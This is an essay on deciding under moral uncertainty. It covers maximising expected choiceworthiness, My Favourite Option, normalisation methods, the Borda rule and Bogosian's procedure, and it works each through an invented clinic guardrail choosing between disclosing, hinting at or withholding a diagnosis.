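Defenders of the rule cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it does not rely on comparing one theory's units with another's. Gustafsson finds the same fault in several other rules that avoid such comparisons. MEC would choose the safe option here, but Gustafsson still sees its dependence on these comparisons as its main drawback and considers the exchange rates between theories arbitrary.

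### Why not choose the option most likely to be right?

My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible, given all one's credences. It removes the problem of counting theories, since Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism would together outweigh utilitarianism. In the clinic case it selects W, because the deontological and virtue evaluators both rate W best and have a combined credence of 0.60, against 0.40 for D.

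The two rules are easy to confuse. *MET* (2026) presents a method for moral reasoning with language models, and one of its prompts offers the model several ways to handle moral uncertainty. One is to assign credibility to competing theories and "choose the most probable answer". That could mean the answer of the most probable theory, which is D, or the answer that is most probably right, which is W. The prompt also lists maximising expected value, which gives D, and maximin, which gives H. The model's choice of method therefore determines the outcome.

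W wins under My Favourite Option because of a weak preference. The virtue evaluator rates W only 0.10 above D, while the consequentialist evaluator rates D 0.80 above W. The rule ignores these margins because it uses only each evaluator's top-ranked option.

MacAskill and Ord show that ignoring the size of differences can also lead an agent in circles. Their example has three theories with almost equal credences, and higher numbers are better:

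| Theory (credence) | A | B | C | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ (33%) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T₂ (33%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| T₃ (34%) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

An agent who holds A is offered B in exchange and accepts, because T₂ and T₃ rank B above A. The agent then swaps B for C, which T₁ and T₂ rank higher, and C for A′, which T₁ and T₃ rank higher. But every theory ranks A′ below A. An agent following MEC would have refused the first swap, because A's expected choiceworthiness is 3.00 and B's is 2.68. A guardrail that rewrote a reply several times, each time keeping the version more likely to be right, could make the reply worse in the same way.

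MacAskill and Ord also argue directly from stakes. Suppose someone is 51% confident that there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, and 49% confident that there is an important one. They could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. Refusing is slightly wrong on the first view, but going ahead is gravely wrong on the second. Both simpler rules recommend going ahead, which seems reckless. Gustafsson objects that this argument assumes the point in dispute. A grave wrong on one theory outweighs a slight wrong on another only if the two theories have a common unit, and someone who denies that they do can reject the example.

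Another of their cases supports compromise. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving it all to Anne produces 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte. Giving it all to Charlotte produces 100 for Charlotte and none for Anne. Splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so neither of the simpler rules would recommend it. Under MEC, splitting has an expected value of 73.5, against 50 for each alternative.

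Like splitting the drug in Susan's case, H is no theory's first choice. MEC can select such an option, but only if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness. In the clinic case, H would need a mean score below 0.42 to be selected. Susan's case doesn't count against the max-risk rule, which would also split the drug if it scored options by how wrong they are, though unlike MEC it doesn't take account of the credence in each theory.

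### The analogy with factual uncertainty

MacAskill and Ord rely on an analogy to argue for multiplying credences by stakes and adding the products, since this doesn't follow from the fact that both matter. Expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, is the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. People apply it to uncertainty about biology, the weather or anything else, and it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions.

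One apparent difference is that a moral theory, if true, is necessarily true, so no real chance is involved. MacAskill and Ord respond with the example of a bet on the thousandth digit of pi. That digit is also fixed by necessity, but someone who hasn't calculated it should be willing to pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7.

They also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or which experiences make something a person. If moral and factual doubts called for different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before deciding what to eat. Guardrail designers can be in a similar position. The 0.45 that the deontological evaluator gives H may reflect doubt about whether the sister will guess the diagnosis or about whether letting her guess it breaks a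 confidence. It would be odd if the guardrail had to distinguish between these two doubts.

Correlated losses are a reason for caution under both moral and factual uncertainty. If consequentialism is false, it is false for every request that the clinic's assistant handles, so the errors from relying on it may not even out over many decisions. Factual errors often do even out, but not always. In the pi example, a thousand bets on the same digit all win or lose together.

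MacAskill and Ord allow for that caution. Their main claim is that whatever theory is right for factual uncertainty is also right for moral uncertainty, and they are open to theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes. A clinic that would accept more than the expected loss to avoid a rare medical disaster can therefore be equally averse to moral risk and still treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Its rule would then lie between the plain mean and the max-risk rule.

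Brian Weatherson doubts that the analogy holds even for choices that affect only oneself. His example is Bob, who knows he won't enjoy an art gallery but can't rule out that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that the example is distorted because visiting a gallery takes time. They think that if two routes home took equally long and one passed fine architecture, Bob should take that one. This seems right, but the intuition is too weak to be much evidence for either side.

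### Demanding too much

MEC can seem to require large sacrifices. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away much of their income to relieve extreme poverty. Anyone who finds this even slightly plausible, and who thinks giving is at least permissible, appears to take no moral risk by giving.

MacAskill and Ord reply that demandingness is already a reason to have a low credence in Singer's view, so using it again as a reason to reject MEC counts it twice. They also argue that giving carries moral risk. If Singer is wrong, people may have better reason to spend the money on themselves or their families, which would make giving slightly wrong.

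The answer then depends on one's credence in Singer's view and on the relative stakes. MacAskill and Ord estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400. Refusing to spend that much seems wrong even if it would give only a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. They infer that not giving, if Singer is right, is at least ten times as bad as giving, if he is wrong, so a credence of 10% is enough to require giving. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the intuition is much weaker, and a credence below 1% might not be enough.

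The reply about moral risk also makes it difficult to account for supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, such as a heroic rescue at great personal sacrifice. Sung argues in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* that counting all of a person's reasons makes such acts impermissible under MEC. If self-interest weighs heavily enough to excuse people from giving, it also weighs against giving for those who give anyway, and it is strange to call their generosity slightly wrong. Horton and Ross also argue in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* that the dominant views are too demanding and incompatible with supererogation, and they propose an account based on which preferences are permissible.

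MacAskill and Ord had anticipated part of this. They say that, on most accounts, an act is supererogatory because of something besides its choiceworthiness, such as the praise it deserves, and MEC doesn't cover praise. For accounts on which there is more reason to do one of two permissible acts, they suggest ranking that act higher and developing a separate theory of which acts are permissible. They thereby concede that MEC isn't a complete theory of permission.

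A guardrail makes no sacrifices, though its users and owners can, so the question of permission affects it more directly. Under MEC, H is inappropriate because D has a better mean, though only by 0.03. A guardrail that enforced this would reject every reply except the best one available, including many good ones. Designers want a range of acceptable replies. A threshold provides one, but MEC doesn't justify where to set it.

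### Whose values go into the sum?

Makins accepts the analogy with factual uncertainty, which he calls the Analogical View, but argues that MEC applies it badly for three reasons. First, many moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, don't assign values to options at all. Second, the values that other theories assign may be impossible to compare, either because the theories measure different things or because nothing fixes their scales. Third, a theory with huge stakes can outweigh all the others even if credence in it is tiny, which a later section discusses.

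Makins attributes all three problems to the fact that MEC takes its values directly from the moral theories, whereas ordinary decision theory starts from what the agent wants. He proposes replacing CWᵢ(a) with d(a | Tᵢ), the strength of the agent's desire for option a on the supposition that theory Tᵢ is true. The rest of the formula stays the same.

In Makins's example, someone is deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's singing. A commandment against lying provides no numbers, but a person can suppose that it is true and judge how much they would then want to tell the truth. All the values are then strengths of one person's desires, so there is no need to convert between different theories' scales. A theory on which the stakes are enormous dominates the decision only if the person would care enormously if it were true.

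A drawback of this change is that it sets no minimum for how much people must care about morality. Makins's subject is instrumental rationality, meaning how well people's choices serve their own ends. Someone who would care little about a strict theory's demands, even if the theory were true, can therefore put small numbers in the formula and be fully rational. Makins accepts this and says that such a person may still deserve moral criticism. He also grants that swamping returns if judging an act right always provides an overriding motive to do it, as one view of motivation holds.

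It isn't obvious whose desires a guardrail should use. The clinic's managers might say that if deontology were true they would very much want to avoid disclosure, and raise the deontology score for D from 0.80 to 0.95. D's mean would become 0.47, and H would win. But they might have chosen 0.95 mainly because they fear a lawsuit. A guardrail exists partly to protect people other than its owner, so giving the owner this much freedom over the numbers defeats some of its purpose.

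Still, Makins describes what designers do more accurately than MEC's defenders do. The figure of 0.80 came from someone's judgement of how strongly the guardrail should resist disclosure if deontology were true, not from any deontological text, and the remedy at least makes that clear.

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal definitions of a moral theory.

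### How averaging dilutes a grave objection

Suppose the deontological evaluator raises its score for D to 1, the highest possible. D's mean becomes 0.04 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.49. The guardrail would now pick H from the three replies, but it would let D through if D were the only reply it checked. The deontological evaluator can't block D by itself, however wrong disclosure is according to its theory.

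More generally, an evaluator whose theory has credence c can add at most c to the mean. If the other evaluators score an option at 0, it can block the option only if c is above the threshold. No theory in the clinic case has a credence above 0.40. With fifteen equally weighted evaluators, a score of 1 from one of them adds less than 0.07. Adding evaluators therefore makes an averaging guardrail less responsive to any single objection, whereas it makes a max-risk guardrail stricter.

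Some dilution is intended, because a mean is supposed to stop one theory from deciding alone when the evaluators agree on the facts and disagree about ethics. Dilution becomes a problem when the lone objection rests on something the other evaluators did not consider. Suppose the patient's file records threats from relatives, and only the deontological evaluator takes this into account. The consequentialist evaluator's score of 0.10 for D is then uninformed. If it also took the threats into account, it might give 0.85, and D's mean would rise to 0.72 even if the other scores stayed the same.

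As with other factual mistakes, changing the credences wouldn't help. A better remedy is to give the other evaluators the facts behind any very high score and have them rescore the option before the guardrail averages the scores.

The scale is also partly responsible, because a score capped at 1 can't show that one wrong is fifty times as bad as another. MEC in its philosophical form has no cap. If the deontological evaluator could give D a 3, D's mean would be 1.19 and the objection would prevail. But without a cap, an evaluator could also give a million, so improbable theories could dominate.

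### Where the credences come from

All of these calculations need credences, and there is little in the literature on MEC about how to get them. MacAskill and colleagues mostly set aside which credences people ought to have, and they stay neutral on whether the formula should use people's actual credences or the ones their evidence supports. This matters for a guardrail because a designer's confidence in consequentialism might be a habit from university that their evidence doesn't support.

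*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) assumes fixed credences and suggests taking them from the system designer's beliefs or from a survey of relevant stakeholders. Takeshita and colleagues used equal weights and supported them with a survey of philosophers. The effect of each choice on the clinic case is easy to calculate. The last row is an invented survey of patients who care strongly about confidentiality:

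| Source | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | D | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (original case) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.505 |
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.467 |
| Philosophers, overlapping answers | 0.307 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.437 | 0.450 | 0.452 |
| Philosophers, single answers only | 0.324 | 0.298 | 0.378 | 0.422 | 0.450 | 0.464 |
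| Patients (invented) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.400 |

D wins in the first four rows, but the guardrail blocks W only when it uses the designer's credences. With the patients' credences, it blocks D and picks W.

The philosophers' figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). Of those who answered the question on normative ethics, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 30.6% consequentialism and 37.0% virtue ethics. Takeshita and colleagues swap the first two figures, giving 32% for consequentialism and 31% for deontology, but this doesn't affect their weights, which are equal. They set each weight to 1, so the weights sum to 3 instead of 1. This doesn't change the order of the options, but it would make a threshold of 0.5 meaningless because the clinic's three replies would all score at least 1.3.

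These percentages aren't credences. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and another 18.2% gave other answers, so the total comes to about 118%. Counting only people who endorsed a single theory gives 19.7% for deontology, 21.4% for consequentialism and 25.0% for virtue ethics. The table rescales both sets to sum to 1, which leaves out everyone who gave another answer, including those who wrote in pluralism. Even without these complications, the share of respondents who favour a theory is weak evidence of how confident each of them is in it. If every philosopher were 51% confident in virtue ethics and 49% confident in deontology, all of them might report leaning towards virtue ethics, and treating that share as a credence would give virtue ethics a credence of 1, which none of them holds.

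The labels are also too broad for an evaluator. In the same survey, 532 respondents leaned towards consequentialism, but only 382 of all respondents would push a man off a footbridge to save five people. At least 150 of those who leaned towards consequentialism therefore didn't give the answer that its simplest form implies. An evaluator built on that form would be given credibility based partly on the support of many people who don't accept it.

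A survey of experts could justify credences if expert opinion tends towards the truth. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear that this holds in philosophy, and they decline to present their results as a guide to which views are true. Their sample is also limited, because only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers they approached completed the survey, and outside six English-speaking countries the target group included only philosophers who publish in English.

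The reason to survey patients and relatives is instead that the people a guardrail affects have some claim to influence it, whether or not they are good judges of moral theory. But this supports calling the results weights, not probabilities that the theories are true, so MacAskill and Ord's analogy with factual uncertainty would no longer apply. Few patients have a view on deontology itself, so someone would also have to infer their credences from their opinions about cases, and it might be simpler to use those opinions directly.

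Equal weights bring back the problem of counting theories, even though they look neutral. If the designer builds two consequentialist evaluators alongside one for deontology and one for virtue ethics, equal weights give consequentialism half the total. A designer who states credences openly at least avoids this, and can defend or revise them when someone objects. The section on impossibility theorems discusses the proposal in *Accounting for Context* to let credences vary with the situation.

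MacAskill and colleagues believe that their approach would work just as well with imprecise credences. Suppose the clinic's designer can justify only a range of credences for consequentialism, from 0.35 to 0.45, with virtue ethics staying at 0.25 and deontology receiving the rest. D's mean then falls from 0.455 to 0.385 across that range. The guardrail should hint at one end of the range and disclose the diagnosis at the other.

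## Putting different theories on one scale

The averages in the last section used the evaluators' scores as given. Suppose the designer doubles every deontological score in the clinic case, to 1.60 for D (disclose), 0.90 for H (hint) and 0.40 for W (withhold). If deontology is a cardinal theory, the new scores represent it just as well as the old ones. But the credence-weighted means are now 0.70 for D, 0.61 for H and 0.58 for W, so the choice changes from D to W.

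Even multiplying the deontological scores by 1.3 puts H first, and any factor above about 1.63 puts W first. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores still doesn't change the ranking, which depends on the size of each theory's unit and not on where its zero lies.

An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how large one theory's differences are relative to another's. The original table contains several. For example, the gap between D and W is 0.80 for consequentialism and 0.60 for deontology, which makes the first gap a third larger, although neither theory implies this.

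Some decisions need no such comparison. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter but isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so she should order it however the two views are put on one scale. The clinic has no option like the risotto, because the consequentialist and deontological evaluators rank every pair of its replies in opposite orders.

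### Two classifiers that both run from 0 to 1

Evaluators can have the same output range without sharing a scale. A classifier's output is usually its confidence in a label, which depends heavily on the training data. Suppose the deontological classifier learned from blatant violations on which annotators agreed, while the virtue classifier learned from subtle judgements of character on which they often split. The first will give many scores near 0 and 1, and the second will stay closer to the middle. Even if both accurately predict how often their annotators would say "wrong", the deontological classifier will have more influence on an average because of the choice of training examples.

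Engineers also often adjust a classifier's confidence after training so that it matches the classifier's actual accuracy. This can spread the scores out or squeeze them together, which can change which reply the system selects even though nobody has reconsidered any ethical question.

Even if a language model rates severity instead of confidence, the designer must still decide whether the gravest wrong in deontology, rated 1, is as bad as the worst outcome in consequentialism, also rated 1.

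### Are any comparisons true?

Sceptics hold that no fact settles such questions, and comparing even very similar theories lends support to their view. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism differ only in how much weight they give to people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that would give each of two people, Annie and Betty, nine more years of life. On both theories, saving both people is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one looks like a natural common unit.

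Suppose that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length, and that saving Annie gives her nine more years. If she is 16, saving her is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If she is 64, saving her is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism. One prioritarian unit then equals about 17 utilitarian units, so the proposed unit changes with the patient's age.

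Brian Hedden gives another example, comparing total utilitarianism with a version that maximises average happiness. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness is worth the same as a unit of total happiness, MEC favours the policy unless the agent thinks the average view is about 12 billion times as likely as the total view. Other exchange rates would make MEC follow the average view in almost every case.

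MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show only that some comparisons are hard. Other comparisons seem obvious. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might differ only over whether animals count. It is natural to think that human lives have the same value on both, and that the version including animals adds further value. People also compare moral views in ordinary speech, as when they say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong but Jane thinks it is an abomination.

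If such comparisons are true, they can't depend only on the pattern of numbers within each theory. Suppose 100 humans are worth 100 on both versions, and adding 800 animals adds 400 on the version that counts them. A rule that gives both versions the same range, from 0 to 100, would reduce the value of the humans to 20 on the version that counts animals. But someone who comes to believe that animals matter needn't value humans less.

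Two theories can rank everything identically and differ only in how much is at stake. Ursula, another character in the book, used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions, and now thinks they are equally bad. She may have decided that omissions are worse than she thought, or that acts are less bad. More is at stake on the first view, so MacAskill and colleagues call it an amplified version of the second. If Ursula held the first view, she might be horrified by all the times she had failed to help.

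One view is that a comparison between theories can be true because the theories have parts in common. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. Sepielli later abandoned this approach because of the inconsistency in the Annie and Betty case. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) bases comparisons on the content of the theories, including their accounts of why things have value. If two theories both value beauty, an agent should assume that beauty matters equally on both unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the clinic, the consequentialist and virtue evaluators might both give weight to the sister's health, so the designer could start there.

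MacAskill and colleagues think Tarsney's approach takes too much for granted, since a sceptic denies that anyone has to make the assumption it relies on. They suggest that choiceworthiness is a quantity like mass. Two physical theories can disagree about an object's mass because both are about the same property. On this account, two moral theories can likewise disagree about how wrong a lie is.

This would explain how a comparison could be true, but not how to find out which comparisons are true. MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating each amplification as a separate theory and dividing one's credence among them. The clinic's designer might split the 0.35 for deontology equally between the original scores and the doubled ones. The means would then be 0.56 for D, 0.53 for H and 0.54 for W, and the guardrail would hint.

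Gustafsson objects that this only moves the arbitrariness from the exchange rate to the credences. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support no particular amplification of it, and he doubts that any argument could. MacAskill and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that intuition can rule out extreme versions, such as a prioritarianism that values an extra year of healthy life in a rich country a million times as much as utilitarianism does. But the clinic's choice depends on whether to multiply the deontological scores by 1.2 or by 1.7, and few people have intuitions that precise.

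### Giving each theory the same range or the same spread

If nothing fixes the exchange rate between theories, a designer can still choose one that treats them even-handedly. This method, called normalisation, rescales each theory's scores by a common statistical standard before adding them.

Ted Lockhart proposed that the best option should count as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalisation. For a theory Tᵢ, with its highest and lowest choiceworthiness taken over the available options, the rescaled value of option a is:

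CWᵢ′(a) = (CWᵢ(a) − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Each theory's best option now gets 1 and its worst gets 0. In the clinic case, the weighted sums are 0.48 for D, 0.43 for H and 0.60 for W, so W wins.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the range depends only on the two extremes. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be. The upper limit is the value of saving 10 billion lives, and the lower limit is that of forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which almost every act is either "fine" or "absolutely wrong". If both theories have the same range across all possible choices, telling a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning the 10 billion to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and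 this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

They prefer variance normalisation, which gives every theory's values the same spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation σ is its square root. If μᵢ is the theory's mean choiceworthiness over m options a₁ to aₘ:

σᵢ² = [(CWᵢ(a₁) − μᵢ)² + … + (CWᵢ(aₘ) − μᵢ)²] / m

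CWᵢ′(a) = (CWᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Sophie's absolutist theory scores nearly all its options at one extreme or the other, so its standard deviation is large for its range. The utilitarian theory scores most options close together, so dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation shrinks the absolutist scores relative to the utilitarian ones.

In the clinic case, with higher numbers better, variance normalisation gives:

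| Evaluator | Standard deviation of scores | D | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.327 | 1.17 | 0.10 | −1.27 |
| Deontological | 0.246 | −1.29 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Virtue | 0.062 | −0.27 | −1.07 | 1.34 |
| Credence-weighted sum | | −0.05 | −0.18 | 0.23 |

W wins again, mainly because of the virtue evaluator. Its original scores ran only from 0.30 to 0.45, so it has by far the smallest standard deviation, and dividing by that magnifies the differences between its scores. One point on its original scale now counts for just over five points on the consequentialist scale.

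The argument for variance normalisation is that it gives theories "equal say", meaning that two theories with the same credence have the same influence. MacAskill and colleagues make this precise in two ways. The first treats each theory as a point in a space with one dimension per option. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind, which is proportional to its standard deviation, and require this distance to be the same for every theory. The second assumes complete uncertainty about how an agent's credences will be divided. It requires that a tiny increase in credence in a theory improve the expected result, by that theory's own measure, by the same amount for every theory. Only variance normalisation satisfies either requirement.

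It's less clear why theories should have an equal say. Sepielli points out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. MacAskill and colleagues agree when the theories' stakes can be compared. They recommend normalisation only for theories whose stakes can't be, where it makes no sense to say that one has higher stakes than another.

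Variance normalisation can make a guardrail act on noise. A theory that rates all the options exactly equally has no effect after normalisation, so if the virtue evaluator gives all three replies 0.400, the other two evaluators' scores determine the result and H wins. But if the virtue evaluator gives D 0.400, H 0.401 and W 0.399, normalisation stretches those differences until they matter as much as any other evaluator's, and W wins. A difference of 0.001 between a classifier's scores may well be noise. A designer who uses variance normalisation therefore needs to set a minimum spread, below which the guardrail treats an evaluator's scores as equal.

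### Scoring options by rank

Range and variance normalisation both need cardinal theories. If a theory only ranks the options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, which comes from voting theory. An option's Borda score on a theory is:

Bᵢ(a) = number of options ranked below a − number of options ranked above a.

The rule multiplies each score by the credence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. With three options and no ties, the best gets 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2. In the clinic case:

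- D: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × (−2) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.1
- H: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5
- W: 0.40 × (−2) + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.4

W wins, as it did under both kinds of normalisation.

The Borda rule can also favour a compromise. In one of the book's cases, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, acquit or order a retrial. Utilitarianism, in which she has 35% credence, ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. Common-sense morality, at 34%, ranks a retrial first and conviction last. A deontological theory, at 31%, ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Conviction is the option most likely to be right, at 35%, but under the Borda rule a retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. A retrial is clearly the better result, since the judge is certain that it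 is at least second best.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, makes two objections. The first is that the Borda rule implicitly turns ordinal theories into cardinal ones. Suppose deontology only ranks W above H above D. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 place H halfway between W and D, which the theory itself doesn't do. MacAskill and colleagues say that the scores are only a method for reaching a decision and don't represent choiceworthiness. That fairly describes their intent, but the decision is still the same as it would be if the gaps between the options were equal.

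Tarsney's second objection concerns how to count options. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, likewise calls the rule implausibly sensitive to "clones", or minor variants of an option. A guardrail could easily run into this problem, because a language model can word the same reply in any number of ways. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts five hints instead of one, making seven options in total, and each evaluator rates the five hints equally. The virtue evaluator ranks D above all five, so D's total rises to 1.3 while W's rises only to 1.2, and the extra hints now lead the guardrail to disclose the diagnosis.

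MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a size, which they call a measure, and have the Borda rule add up sizes instead of counting options. If the five hints together have the same size as the original hint, W wins again. Variance normalisation needs the same fix. Tarsney doubts there is any natural way to assign the sizes without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Gustafsson adds that sizes help when someone divides one option into several, but not when a duplicate is added as a new option, because it increases the total size of options of its kind without giving the agent a new moral reason.

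Tarsney's alternative compares options in pairs and keeps those that no other option defeats in a strong sense. In the clinic case it selects W, which beats both D and H by a credence of 0.60 to 0.40. Rephrasing H any number of times doesn't change that.

### Which options should set the scale?

The clinic calculations measured range, spread and rank over only the three available replies, which MacAskill and colleagues call a narrow approach. A broad approach measures them over a wider set, in principle every possible option. The choice of approach can change the decision.

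Suppose the clinic calculates the standard deviation of each evaluator's risk scores for replies to a thousand past questions about test results. The invented figures are 0.30 for the consequentialist and deontological evaluators and 0.25 for the virtue evaluator. Dividing the original risk scores by these figures and weighting them by credence gives 1.47 for D, 1.58 for H and 1.73 for W. Lower is better, so D wins, whereas W won in the narrow version. The virtue evaluator gives high risk scores to some of the past replies, so its small differences between D, H and W stay small after scaling.

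The broad approach can therefore recognise that a choice matters more under one theory than under another. Sepielli objects to narrow methods because they can't do this, and because they imply inconsistent comparisons. A difference on one theory may outweigh a difference on another in one decision, while the same two differences are ranked the other way in the next. MacAskill and colleagues answer that narrow methods involve no claims about how theories really compare, so they can't be self-contradictory.

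Narrow methods can also change their choice when losing options disappear. With five hints available, the Borda rule chose D, but it chooses W if the assistant deletes four of them. MacAskill and colleagues admit that someone could reasonably prefer broad methods for this reason. They tentatively favour narrow ones, partly because nobody could calculate where a reply ranks among all conceivable options. Another problem with broad methods is that some theories have no best or worst possible option. Under total utilitarianism, for instance, adding more happy people always makes a world better, so the theory's range is infinite.

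A guardrail designer can avoid infinities by using a finite reference set, but someone has to choose the set, and the choice can change the verdict. If the clinic used all its past enquiries, most of which were about appointments, the deontological evaluator might rarely flag anything. Suppose that its standard deviation over this set is 0.15 and the other two evaluators' standard deviations stay the same. The totals become 2.40 for D, 2.10 for H and 1.97 for W, so W wins, although the clinic's question about the sister hasn't changed.

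### A procedure for machines

Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, combined these methods into a procedure that a machine could follow. As Takeshita and colleagues explain it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Merge all the cardinal theories that can be compared with one another into a single theory. Its credence is the sum of theirs, and its values are their credence-weighted average.
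2. Give each ordinal theory's options Borda scores.
3. Divide the scores of the merged theory, each ordinal theory and each remaining cardinal theory by their standard deviations.
4. Multiply the results by the credences, add them up and choose the option with the highest total.

In the third step, Bogosian takes the standard deviation over a representative "general set" of actions, which might not include the options at hand. Takeshita and colleagues, whose work a later section covers, built classifiers to run the procedure. They found it difficult to choose a general set, so they took the standard deviation over the options at hand instead.

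The procedure uses as much information as each theory provides, but the designer must first decide which theories are comparable. Suppose deontology is ordinal in the clinic case, while consequentialism and virtue ethics are cardinal and share a scale. The first step merges them into one theory with a credence of 0.65, and D beats W. If the designer instead treats virtue ethics as incomparable with consequentialism, its small differences get magnified separately, and W wins. With each theory's mean subtracted, which doesn't affect the ranking, the totals are:

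| Treatment of consequentialism and virtue ethics | D | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable, so merged | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Incomparable, so kept separate | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.25 |

Merging before normalising can also have a perverse effect. MacAskill and colleagues use the following case against a similar procedure that works in several stages, and it causes the same trouble here. An agent has a credence of 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B above C. The other two theories are comparable and give these values:

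| Theory (credence) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₂ (2/9) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T₃ (3/9) | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Merging the two theories gives values of 8 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C. The theories largely cancel out, but dividing by the small standard deviation that remains magnifies C's slight lead. The merged theory also has the larger credence, 5/9, so C wins.

If the agent then rejects T₂ completely, its credences become 4/7 for the ordinal theory and 3/7 for T₃, and it chooses A. The agent therefore chooses T₂'s top-ranked option only after rejecting T₂.

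MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by keeping comparable theories separate but dividing all their values by one standard deviation, calculated from those values together. T₂ and T₃ then cancel out without any magnification, and A wins both before and after the agent rejects T₂. A designer who follows Bogosian's procedure should make this change.

### The cost of avoiding comparisons

When there are only two options, the narrow methods all ignore how much better a theory rates one than the other. Range normalisation gives the better option 1 and the worse one 0, and both variance normalisation and the Borda rule give them 1 and −1. Unless a theory is indifferent, the winner is the option whose supporting theories have more total credence. This affects any guardrail that compares one proposed reply with a refusal. If the clinic's guardrail has only D and W to choose from, it picks W by 0.60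 credence to 0.40, and would do so even if the virtue evaluator preferred W by only 0.001.

Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory, described in the last section, therefore applies to these methods too. Each narrow method picks the bold option that suits whichever theory the news favours, even though always choosing the safe option has a better expected result on both theories.

Gustafsson gives a second version of this example to which one could not object that the options conveniently change with the news. In this version, a coin toss unrelated to the news decides which choice the agent faces. The safe option is now worth 6 on both theories. After heads, the bold option is worth 7 on T₁ and 1 on T₂, and after tails these values are reversed. An agent using a narrow method chooses the bold option only when it is worth 7 on the theory that the news has favoured.

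Suppose again that the news raises the agent's credence in the favoured theory to 0.6. If T₁ is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the news favours it, and the agent then gets 7 or 6, depending on the coin. Otherwise the agent gets 6 or 1. The expected value is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3, and it is the same if T₂ is true. Always choosing the safe option would give 6.

Gustafsson considers whether a wider comparison set would help. Using all possible options leads back to the problem with infinities. MacAskill and colleagues can sometimes avoid that problem by giving options sizes based on the agent's original credences about which options might arise. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on what the agent once expected. In his first example, the agent could instead compare all the plans available at the start. This leads to the safe choice, but it makes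 the decision depend on options the agent can no longer reach.

He thinks any method that avoids comparisons has this problem. Without a common unit, the agent in the first example knows only that two theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible. It's hard to see what the agent could do except follow the more credible one, and doing this every time leads to the worse plan.

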